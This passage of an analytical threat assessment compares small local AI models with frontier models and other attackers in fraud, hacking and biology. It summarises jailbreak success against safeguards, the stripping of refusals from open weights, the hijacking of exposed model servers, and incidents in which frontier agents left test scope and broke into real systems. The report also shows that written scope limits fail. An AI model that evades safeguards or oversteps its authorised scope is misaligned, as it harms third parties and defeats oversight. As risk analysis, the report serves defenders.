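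A few large cases can dominate such figures. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering company, sent fraudsters about $26 million after a video call with faked versions of senior executives. That loss is nearly as large as the total losses Americans reported from AI-related business email fraud in 2025.

### What a small model replaces

Mass phishers can already reuse a template for free, so a model can't make each additional message cheaper. It can vary the wording, which makes the messages harder for filters to group together, and write in languages the sender doesn't know.

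Fraud that depends on long conversations can already use cheap or forced human labour. Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI says that criminal groups in Southeast Asia run much of it, using trafficked workers. Replacing these workers with a model would save little in wages, but a model can let each worker handle more victims, in more languages. *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, describes a talk by Eric Huber, who investigates such groups for TD Bank. Huber showed a tool that clones voices and drafts replies from a victim's profile, and said that such tools "help some poor person do the scamming" but don't automate it.

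Fraudsters can also use free hosted models, which write better than most small ones, without needing their own hardware. Providers can ban fraudsters they catch, but a scam email often looks like ordinary business correspondence, so a provider has less reason to refuse it than a request to break into a computer. A small local model therefore adds less for ordinary fraudulent writing than for content that providers readily recognise and refuse. Its main advantage may be that the fraudster can give it stolen personal data without showing the data to anyone else.

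### What still limits a campaign

A fraud earns money only if messages arrive, people reply, someone keeps the conversation going and the payment goes through. In an invented example, a gang's accounts can deliver 10,000 messages a week, 1% of recipients reply, the staff can manage 50 conversations, and one in ten of those conversations ends in a payment.

| What changes | Replies | Conversations | Payments |
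|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| A model writes ten times as many messages | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| A model writes better messages that double the replies | 200 | 50 | 5 |
| The model also takes over the conversations | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| The same, but the gang can receive only 12 payments | 200 | 200 | 12 |

The extra messages in the second row add nothing because the gang has no way to deliver them. The large gain comes only when the model handles the conversations and does so as well as the staff. That is a big assumption for a fraud that lasts weeks, since small models tend to lose track of long tasks.

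Fraudsters can get accounts and reach victims more easily than they could if platforms were stricter. FTC testimony reported in PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* indicates that they most often make contact by text message, but that the largest losses start on social media. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Meta lets suspicious advertisers collect up to 32 automated strikes for financial fraud before it bans them. If platforms acted sooner, fraudsters would need more accounts for the same number of victims, however easily they could write messages.

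Fraud victims can keep trusting a scammer for a long time. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% didn't know they were being defrauded. These frauds relied on fake trading sites and invented profits as well as conversation. A small model could write the text for such a site, but the site still has to stay online and accept money.

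Defenders get their last chance to stop a fraud when the criminals collect the money. The FBI tried to freeze payments in 3,900 cases in 2025 and stopped $679 million, or 58% of the money at stake. In one case, criminals tried to take more than $6 million from a city in Oregon through a bank account that the FBI had flagged the month before. The bank recognised the account, and the city's bank recalled the transfer. But the money the FBI froze equals only about 3% of all reported losses, and more than half of those losses involved cryptocurrency, which is often harder to recover. Some gangs avoid banks by sending couriers to collect cash or gold from victims' homes, which requires a person for each collection. Americans reported about 725 such cases in 2025, with losses of $312 million.

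## How small local models compare with larger ones

A fraudster can often make do with a small model, because a scam email needs only passable prose. Break-ins demand more, so an attacker has more reason to want a larger model. How much the larger model would add depends on what one compares, and people often run three comparisons together:

- A small open-weight model and a large one. No provider supervises either, so what matters is how well each works and what hardware it needs.
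- An open-weight model and a closed frontier model. To compare ability alone, researchers test both without safeguards.
- A model with its provider's safeguards and the same model without them. The ability is the same, but an attacker may not be able to use it.

Mixing these up leads to mistakes in both directions. Reports that open models are a few months behind the frontier usually refer to models that need a rack of data-centre chips. In reported cases of a frontier model breaking into a well-defended network, the testers had usually switched off safeguards that a criminal would face.

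### Small and large open-weight models

In a September 2026 report, Mozilla grouped open models by the hardware they need and compared their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many general tests. The best model that ran on one graphics processor scored 40 and the best that fitted on one server scored 52.6, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Those scores were 23 and 10 points below the top score. If "one graphics processor" includes data-centre chips, the best model for a gaming card may score below 40.

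In some tests, a model's generation matters more than its size. In Palisade's replication test, a newer model with 27 billion parameters succeeded more often than an older one with 122 billion. The older model is a mixture of experts that uses about 10 billion parameters for each token, while the newer one uses all 27 billion, so the newer model did more computation per token despite being smaller. Air and colleagues report that the older model also refused the task in a much larger share of runs than the newer one (77 of 124).

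Anthropic has tested GLM-5.3-Flash, a reduced version of the large open model GLM-5.3. Given public information about two flaws in Chrome, Flash combined them into a working attack. According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, this cost $20.40 and took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of a person's. But Flash is small only compared with GLM-5.3, and may not fit on a gaming card. Starting from known flaws is also much easier than finding new ones.

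### What AISLE's small models were given

The best-known case for small models comes from AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws by itself. AISLE took some of the flaws Anthropic showcased and gave the relevant code to cheaper models, most of them open-weight. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models given the main example, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, recognised it.

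AISLE also tested models on a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, and on a short Java program that looks vulnerable but isn't. To find the OpenBSD flaw, a model must work out what happens when very large numbers overflow. AISLE later gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each, to see whether they would recognise it as safe. The table shows AISLE's own grades for the open-weight models that took most of these tests.

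| Model | Parameters | Java program | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw | Repaired code judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 20 billion | right | found | C | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | wrong | found | B+ | not tested |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | right | found | F | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 120 billion | wrong | found | A+ | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | right | found | B- | 0 of 3 |
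| Kimi K2 | about 1 trillion | right | found | A- | 0 of 3 |

Fort concludes that security ability is "jagged", with no model best at everything, and that the system around the model matters more than the model. The Java test supports the first point well, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 got it wrong and a 20-billion-parameter model got it right. The Decoder reports similar unevenness among frontier models in a separate test by the company Vidoc, where Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

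The finding about small models is weaker than it looks. AISLE describes GPT-OSS-120b by the 5.1 billion parameters it uses per token, but a computer has to store all 120 billion. At 4 bits each, they need about 60 GB, nearly twice the memory of the largest consumer graphics card. No model in the table that would fit on such a card worked out the OpenBSD flaw in full.

The models also had a lot of help. AISLE had already selected the faulty function, sometimes from a project with hundreds of thousands of files, and told the models that the function handled data from the network. When AISLE asked how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, it told them which protections were missing. Mythos had to work these things out itself. Mythos also found a way around a tight limit on the size of the attack, which none of AISLE's models found. Several suggested other ways, but AISLE didn't try them. Fort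 says the tests don't show an open model finding and exploiting such a flaw from start to finish.

The models wrongly called the repaired code vulnerable in 12 of 18 runs. A model that calls everything vulnerable would have scored perfectly on the original FreeBSD test, so a correct answer there is weak evidence that the model can tell vulnerable code from safe code. It is still some evidence, because the models also calculated roughly how much space the flaw left for an attack.

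False alarms matter less to an attacker than to a defender. If a model checked 10,000 functions, ten of them faulty, and wrongly flagged two-thirds of the rest, it would produce about 6,660 false alarms. The real number might be much lower, because ordinary code is probably easier to clear than code that someone has just repaired. If a defender sent all of these alarms to volunteer programmers, the programmers would soon start ignoring them. An attacker could test them automatically on a private copy of the software, using only computing time.

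Someone still has to build the system that does this. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a follow-up in which OpenAI's small closed model GPT-5.4-nano spotted a flaw more than 20 years old but couldn't reliably write its answer in the requested format. AISLE's engineers had to write a surprising amount of code just to read its output. As in the single-machine tests, experts supplied much of the skill.

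Tests that are too easy or too hard can also make very different models look equal. The consultancy Booz Allen found that open and closed models all scored near the maximum when asked to find a flaw it had planted. On a real, unseen flaw in a large software library, all nine models scored zero, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. The FreeBSD test was probably too easy. The OpenBSD test separated the models much better, and the small ones did worse on it.

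### Open-weight and closed frontier models

Large open-weight models come close to closed ones on short tasks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. It was further behind on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, where it matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. UK AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks, but the result is consistent with errors building up over long tasks.

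Kimi K3, a larger open model, came out in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government testing centre CAISI, tested it on the same network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It took over the whole network in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

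The gap was wider on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. Kimi K3 never turned a flaw into full control of the target, while the leading closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. GLM-5.3, released in August, did better than Kimi K3. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's own runs of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only four months before GLM-5.3 was released.

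Closed models were already ahead of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, at multistage attacks. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, gave GLM-5.3 13 of these attacks, all based on real incidents. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Because it never completed the other ten, its average success rate was at most 23%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports averages on the same benchmark of 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for the newer GPT-6 Astra.

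### The UK's hardest network test

On December 1, 2026, UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had strong security settings and no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, tested them and built their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks.

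| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

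Several conditions favoured the models. UK AISI had switched off their safeguards. Security software was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. The researchers had also turned off one of Windows' stronger protections, which didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked recent security updates. The researchers accidentally misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, though the models still had no passwords. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that UK AISI plans to run separate tests starting outside and inside the network.

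These conditions limit what the result implies about real companies, but they don't explain the difference between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time under the same conditions. The published results include no open-weight model, but GLM-5.3 would probably have failed too, because it did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's attacks. A model that fits on a gaming card would have had even less chance. A small local model therefore seems to be a poor substitute for the best closed models against a well-configured network, though the difference may hardly matter against a home router with a factory password.

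### With and without the provider's safeguards

An attacker who opens an ordinary account gets the frontier model with its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around those safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each request to Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. But a long attack needs many answers, and each refusal gives OpenAI another reason to look at the account. OpenAI also refuses more kinds of request from accounts it considers risky.

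Skilled attackers can often get round safeguards. The UK's science ministry, DSIT, reported in December 2025 that the UK AI Security Institute had found ways round the safeguards of every system it tested (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). The time its experts needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. Safeguards therefore delay a persistent expert and add a risk of exposure, but they may stop a beginner entirely.

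Open-weight models have much weaker safeguards. UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro only occasionally refused a hacking task, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks in the joint study. After Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3's weights to make it refuse less, it still did most of its normal work. Even an unaltered model may refuse in one setting and comply in another. In Booz Allen's tests, one model declined a task that a version of it tuned for security work carried out.

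The safeguards therefore narrow the gap between closed and open models for an attacker. A criminal's alternative to GLM-5.3 is a GPT-6.2 Astra that usually refuses, on an account that OpenAI may close, rather than the version that broke into Zero Energy.

### What each class costs to run

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card that can run a small model, costs under $2,500. Spread over three years of constant use, that is about 10 cents an hour, and electricity adds about 8 cents. Air and colleagues give rental prices of $1 to $2 an hour for one A100, the data-centre card that ran their 27-billion-parameter model, and $5 to $8 an hour for the two H100s that ran their 122-billion-parameter model.

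The last three rows of the table apply the H100 price of $2.50 to $4 per card to larger models. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, so 20 H100s with 80 GB each would barely hold them. Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3 has at least 64 processors.

| Model | Hardware | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Small model at home | One gaming card | about $0.18, plus the rest of the computer |
| 27 billion parameters | One rented A100 | $1–2 |
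| 122 billion parameters | Two rented H100s | $5–8 |
| GLM-5.2 at 4 bits | Eight rented H100s | $20–32 |
| Kimi K3, bare minimum | 20 rented H100s | $50–80 |
| Kimi K3, Mozilla's configuration | 64 processors at the H100 price | $160–256 |

An attacker who wants these prices also has to get the model working. Mozilla says that Kimi K3 is open but that most people who have a copy can't run it.

Using a hosted copy of a large open model costs far less than renting the hardware to run it. UK AISI estimates that 100 million tokens, enough for one long run on The Last Ones, cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker who rented eight H100s for 15 hours would pay $300 to $480. Providers can charge less because they share each machine among many customers, while an attacker who wants privacy has to pay for the whole machine, including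 idle time.

A model that is cheap to run may still be expensive per success. If every attempt in Palisade's test took an hour, the 27-billion-parameter model would cost $3 to $6 per working copy and the 122-billion-parameter model $26 to $42, not counting refusals. Here the smaller model costs less and gets better results. But on Zero Energy, a lower hourly cost wouldn't help if the model never succeeded. The $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra needed would run a gaming card for about 39 days, but it is doubtful that a small model could do anything useful in that time, given how often such models repeat their failures.

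Some models do better with more computing. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, measured the longest hacking tasks that models could complete half the time, based on how many hours an expert would need. GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when its budget was raised from two million tokens to ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. But that is a frontier model, and Nordio and Lotto's small models still couldn't solve most of their puzzles with extra attempts.

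### How long frontier abilities take to reach a gaming card

Most estimates of the lag behind closed models concern open-weight models of any size. They measure how much earlier a closed model first performed as well as a given open one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, sebastianraschka.com, 2026) uses a general index designed for comparisons over time. On December 3, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. *The Epoch Brief* reports that Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch AI measured a general lag of four months since January 2026.

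Estimates of the lag in hacking are mostly longer. Epoch AI's latest, published on October 16, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The US testing centre CAISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro eight months behind in a wider set of fields that included hacking, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
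|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open model, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Emberson and Edwards | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | Length of task, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus | Hacking, open models | 5.7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
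| The Decoder, on CAISI | Five fields, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability on one gaming card, to August 2025 | 6–12 months |

Only the last row is about hardware that people have at home, and its data are more than a year old. One pair of models in Epoch AI's data illustrates that row's result. In July 2025, Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 with about 30 billion parameters. It was slightly ahead of OpenAI's o1, released nearly eight months earlier, on one general index and slightly behind on three other measures.

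If the same lag holds for GPT-6 Astra, which was leading mathematics benchmarks by mid-September 2026, a gaming card should run a model of similar general ability between March and September 2027. Hacking ability may take longer. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match Astra at hacking during 2027, Help Net Security reports, but the first to do so will probably be very large. If that takes seven months and shrinking the model takes another 17, as estimated from Puri's trend for GLM-5.2, the ability would reach a gaming card around September 2028. Together, these estimates give an 18-month range, from March 2027 to September 2028, and don't justify a narrower one.

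### Why benchmark lag can mislead

Measuring the lag in months also makes it hard to see the gap in ability. Lyptus found that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, a model 12 months behind can complete tasks only about a quarter as long. When frontier models can complete tasks that take an expert three hours, that model is limited to tasks that take an expert about 42 minutes.

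Several things make small and open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI warns that developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer than benchmark scores suggest. DeepSeek presented V4-Pro as roughly level with the best US models of early 2026, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, released eight months earlier. Memorised code can also inflate results. When Irregular hid flaws in public software for GLM-5.3 to find, the model's memory of the code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model keeps this advantage without internet access, but an attacker wouldn't have it against a company's private software.

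General ability can also be a poor guide to particular attacks, because models with similar average scores can differ in whether they can complete a specific step. When Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights, the model was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index. On ExploitBench, it had never achieved full control, while the leading closed models did so about half the time.

On the other hand, UK AISI probably underestimated open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Attackers can also train a small model for one narrow job, as the privilege-escalation study did, so they don't need it to match larger models at everything else. For easy targets such as neglected TV boxes, the gap between small and frontier models hardly matters.

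The choice of tests also affects the trend. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that each benchmark suits a particular era of models, so judging every generation by one fixed set is a mistake. Older tests eventually become too easy to separate the best models, which makes the gap appear to close.

Greater ability also does not lead to harm immediately. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise after the launch of Claude Fable 5 in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. Such polls would miss most attacks on companies, and three months is a short time to look for a change.

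### Biological weapons

Little of this applies to biological weapons. An attacker can copy a working program in seconds, but producing a pathogen takes materials, equipment and practical skill. Someone can read a model's explanation of a laboratory method and still lack the skill to carry it out.

The most direct evidence is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They tested 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This doesn't rule out a moderate effect. If the trial had two equal groups and half of the unaided group completed a task, about two-thirds of the aided group would have needed to complete it for a significant difference.

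The British government gives a less reassuring account, based on UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers tests of more than 30 frontier systems over two years. DSIT says these systems outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would once have been beyond them. This may be compatible with the earlier finding, since a model could help with some tasks without making a clear difference across a whole set of them.

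The trial is still relevant to local models because Epoch AI estimates that a model running on a gaming card could match the general ability of the best mid-2025 models by mid-2026. Even if the novices had the best models of the time, a small local model might now give similar help. But general tests predict the quality of laboratory advice no better than they predict hacking ability, and smaller models may lack the rarer facts that matter most when an experiment goes wrong.

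Open-weight protein models raise a separate problem, because a local agent could run these specialised tools alongside its language model. Developers can leave dangerous data out of the training, and UK AISI reported in October 2026 that this was effective and did little damage to the model's other abilities. The protection may not last, however, because someone who has the weights can train the model further.

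None of this evidence comes from a laboratory comparison of a small local model with a frontier model. A trial could make that comparison by giving the same harmless tasks to three groups of novices, one with internet search, one with a small model and one with a frontier model without safeguards. It would still leave out trained biologists, who already have the practical skills that novices lack and so might gain more from a model's advice or might have little need of it.

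## How local agents compare with other threat actors

The table compares small local agents with four other sources of harm. It is based on documented cases, so it shows what each source has done so far, which may be much less than what that source could do.

| Source of harm | Reach | Ability to adapt | What it depends on | Recorded harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small local agents | Three servers in a chain, in one test | Limited, unless someone supplies a plan | Suitable hardware and a good harness | No confirmed victims |
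| Operators of ordinary worms and botnets | Over two million devices (Kimwolf) | The program follows fixed rules until its operators rewrite it | Known flaws, and often control servers | Over $10 billion from one worm (NotPetya) |
| Criminal groups | Victims in most countries and industries | High, but skilled people are scarce | Servers, accounts and ways to collect money | Billions of dollars a year |
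| State groups using frontier models | About 30 organisations in one campaign | High | The model's provider | A few successful break-ins in that campaign |
| Frontier agents that exceed their instructions | A handful of organisations | High | The developer's own computers | Copied and deleted data |

Small local agents have done the least harm of the five threat actors. But most of the evidence that they can break into anything dates from 2026, so their short history is a poor guide to the next few years. A more useful question is what they could add to the damage the others already do.

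### Worms and botnets without AI

NotPetya, one of the costliest worms, used no language model. In June 2017 it spread from a Ukrainian accounting program into companies around the world and destroyed data on the machines it reached. Western governments attribute it to Russian military intelligence, and the White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. A month earlier another worm, WannaCry, had hit more than 200,000 computers, and Britain's health department put the cost to the National Health Service at £92 million.

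NotPetya collected passwords on each machine and tried them on others, much as the Toronto worm did. A fixed program can therefore do some of the things that make an agent seem adaptable. But NotPetya did the same thing to every victim, while an agent might work out which files a particular company would pay to get back.

The Kimwolf botnet is the best comparison for an AI worm on household devices. Synthient's *a broken system fueling botnets* puts its size at more than two million devices. XLab, a Chinese security firm, saw 2.7 million internet addresses but estimated at least 1.8 million devices, because home connections change address and one device can account for several.

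According to Krebs on Security (2026), the operators of the Kimwolf botnet got into home networks through residential proxy services, which rent out other people's internet connections. This let them get past the router and reach TV boxes and digital photo frames that accept commands from anyone on the same network. The operators made money by installing apps, selling the owners' bandwidth and renting out the botnet for attacks that flood websites with traffic.

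After one takedown of its control servers, Kimwolf grew from almost nothing back to two million devices in a couple of days. The AI worm that Zhou and Freeman describe would need about nine weeks to reach that size if it doubled every three days. Breaking into a device without a password takes no reasoning, so a worm that has to carry a language model is at a disadvantage against such devices.

Zhou and Freeman also used Kimwolf to estimate how far an AI worm could spread. The Herald reports that they call the estimate rough because it rests on one type of gadget and one past botnet.

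An agent could add more harm when the usual way of infecting devices is blocked. Synthient's founder matched new Kimwolf infections in December 2025 to addresses from a single proxy company, IPIDEA, which then blocked the route. A fixed program like Kimwolf can't look for another way in, so its operators have to. They apparently kept working, since Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a new variant on February 3, 2026. An agent that could find new routes would save them this work, but nobody has yet seen a small model find one outside a laboratory.

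Like local agents, some existing malware has no off switch. The cryptocurrency miner that Akamai found on its decoy model server passes messages directly between infected machines, which leaves defenders no central server to block. If someone stops the miner, it restarts within 15 minutes.

### Criminal groups

Criminals can already automate much of their work with hosted models. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a group that had already broken into an organisation's cloud systems. In less than six hours, the group used a coding chatbot to build a team of agents, then planned and carried out a mass theft of passwords. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, says in Hindustan Times that most attackers still target known flaws that nobody has fixed, but much faster and on a larger scale.

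In a case the security company Sysdig named JadePuffer, an AI agent seems to have run the whole attack. According to The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026), it broke in, stole credentials and wiped a production database, then left a ransom demand that the victim could never meet. It later returned to the same server with a program designed to destroy trained AI models. Sysdig estimates that retraining would cost $75,000 to $500,000 per model.

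The second attack nearly failed because the agent couldn't download its ransomware from inside the isolated part of the server it had entered. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* reports that the agent wrote six scripts in under five and a half minutes and found a method that worked. Small models were particularly bad at this kind of recovery in the single-machine tests, so one of them might well have got stuck at the failed download.

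A small local agent would add little to an established gang's skills. It would reduce what the gang spends on AI models and keep its requests private, but the gang would still need a way to get paid.

### State groups with frontier models

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The AI did an estimated 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in only occasionally. It also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret.

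The 80–90% figure measures the AI's share of the work, not its success rate. If people do only 10–20% of the work, and their time is what limits the group, the same staff can handle five to ten times as many targets as they could without AI. If a small local model could do half the work, they could handle only twice as many. A model that needs more help is therefore much less useful for a large campaign, even if it completes many of the individual steps.

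To get this capability, the group had to expose its requests to Anthropic, which closed the accounts and warned the victims over about ten days. Anthropic could not have seen the requests or intervened if the group had run a model on its own hardware. But a state can afford to run a large open-weight model privately, so it has little reason to settle for a small one.

### Frontier agents that exceed their instructions

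In 2026, frontier models entered real systems that nobody had meant them to attack. Anthropic has described four such incidents, which involved four models and seven test runs of about 10 to 34 hours each. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave it access.

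- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed before the site removed it within an hour. One of them leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it realised that the target was real.
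- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

OpenAI's models went further in one respect. They used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then got into Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. They also entered another outside system because it held information about the benchmark they were trying to solve. In both companies' incidents, the models seem to have been pursuing their assigned tasks rather than goals of their own.

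The methods in Anthropic's incidents were mostly basic, such as guessing weak passwords. A less capable model could use them too, but small models tend to lose track of a job long before 34 hours. Anthropic found that the live monitors it has since introduced reliably catch this behaviour, but the operator of a local agent doesn't have to run one.

Written limits don't reliably keep an agent in scope. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. Nobody has run this experiment on small models. Still, a security tester who gives a local agent a list of permitted targets would be wise to enforce the list in the harness or the network.

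### Attacks and prototypes with local models

By early December 2026 there seemed to be no confirmed break-in in which a locally run model chose the steps. PROMPTSTEAL and most later malware with a built-in AI feature call hosted models. One recent example, VOLTA-AUTODOXER, steals passwords and personal data, then uses a hosted model to rank the victim's assets by how much money a thief could get for them. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude* says the malware can also send the stolen data without this ranking, so the theft doesn't depend on the model.

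Attackers have come closest to using local models by hijacking models that other people run on servers left open to the internet. Three security companies recorded what attackers sent to such servers, or to decoys the companies had set up to look like them.

| Case, 2026 | What the agent was supposed to attack | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Zenity Labs, March | A real French auction site | The decoy blocked the attempt |
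| Sysdig, June | Practice machines on private networks | The operator was still developing the tool |
| Symantec, summer | Any vulnerable systems it could find | The decoy recorded the instructions without running them |

The March case was an attempted attack on a real target. Zenity Labs' *bring your own agent* reports that someone sent a decoy a 140,000-character prompt containing the full instructions for an autonomous hacking agent. The sender named the auction site as the target and then repeatedly told the agent to retry, which suggests a person was steering it. A second operator connected 150 hacking tools to another decoy but named no target.

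The June tool is the best evidence that attackers want small models for this work. In *LLMjacking evolved*, Michael Clark (2026) describes a session of about eight and a half hours in which the tool handed one stage of an attack after another to a hijacked server. Three of the seven models it requested were small, with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters. In one version, the model could only propose an action, and ordinary code decided whether it had worked. That design suits a small model that misreads its own results. But the tool attacked only practice machines, and Sysdig says its purpose is unclear and could be legitimate.

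Symantec's decoy received the most ambitious instructions. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that the agent was told to look for new targets, steal databases and install cryptocurrency miners, working for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests during the monitoring period, most of them from people or programs looking for usable models and credentials.

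These operators have probably tried more than decoys. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 scanned 7,675 open servers on November 10 and found signs of outside access on 4,209 of them, or 55%. The signs were mostly unfamiliar entries in the servers' lists of models, which show that strangers had access but not what they did with it. Somebody has probably used a hijacked model against a real target by now, but it is not known whether the model was small or whether the attack succeeded.

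### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

A local model leaves no provider logs or API key, which are two of the main signs that an attacker used AI. If the model runs on the attacker's own computer, the victim may see only a series of commands that a person or a script could also have sent.

Investigators who recognise AI-written code may still be unable to tell which model wrote it or where that model ran. In early 2026 IBM found a malicious program, which it named Slopoly, on a server during a ransomware attack. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* concludes that a language model probably wrote the program and that its quality suggests a less advanced model, but IBM could not determine which one. It could have been a small model on a criminal's laptop or an old hosted one. In May, Sysdig watched an agent reach a company's internal database but couldn't see which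 model it used. JadePuffer's actions on the victim's server also don't reveal where its model ran.

Anthropic's incidents show how much detection can depend on logs. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic found the first three incidents only by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and that search missed a fourth from January. It later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. If a local agent had done the same things, no provider could have searched the transcripts, and some of the victims might never have found out.

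Attacks with local models could be much less likely to enter the public record than attacks with hosted ones. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose investigators recognise a model's involvement in 5% of attacks from evidence at the victim's end, and providers catch half of the attacks that use their models. Out of 100 attacks with hosted models, just over half would be identified as involving a model, compared with 5 out of 100 with local models. If there had been 20 attacks with local models, there would be a 36% chance that none had been identified as such. With 60 attacks, the chance would fall to about 5%.

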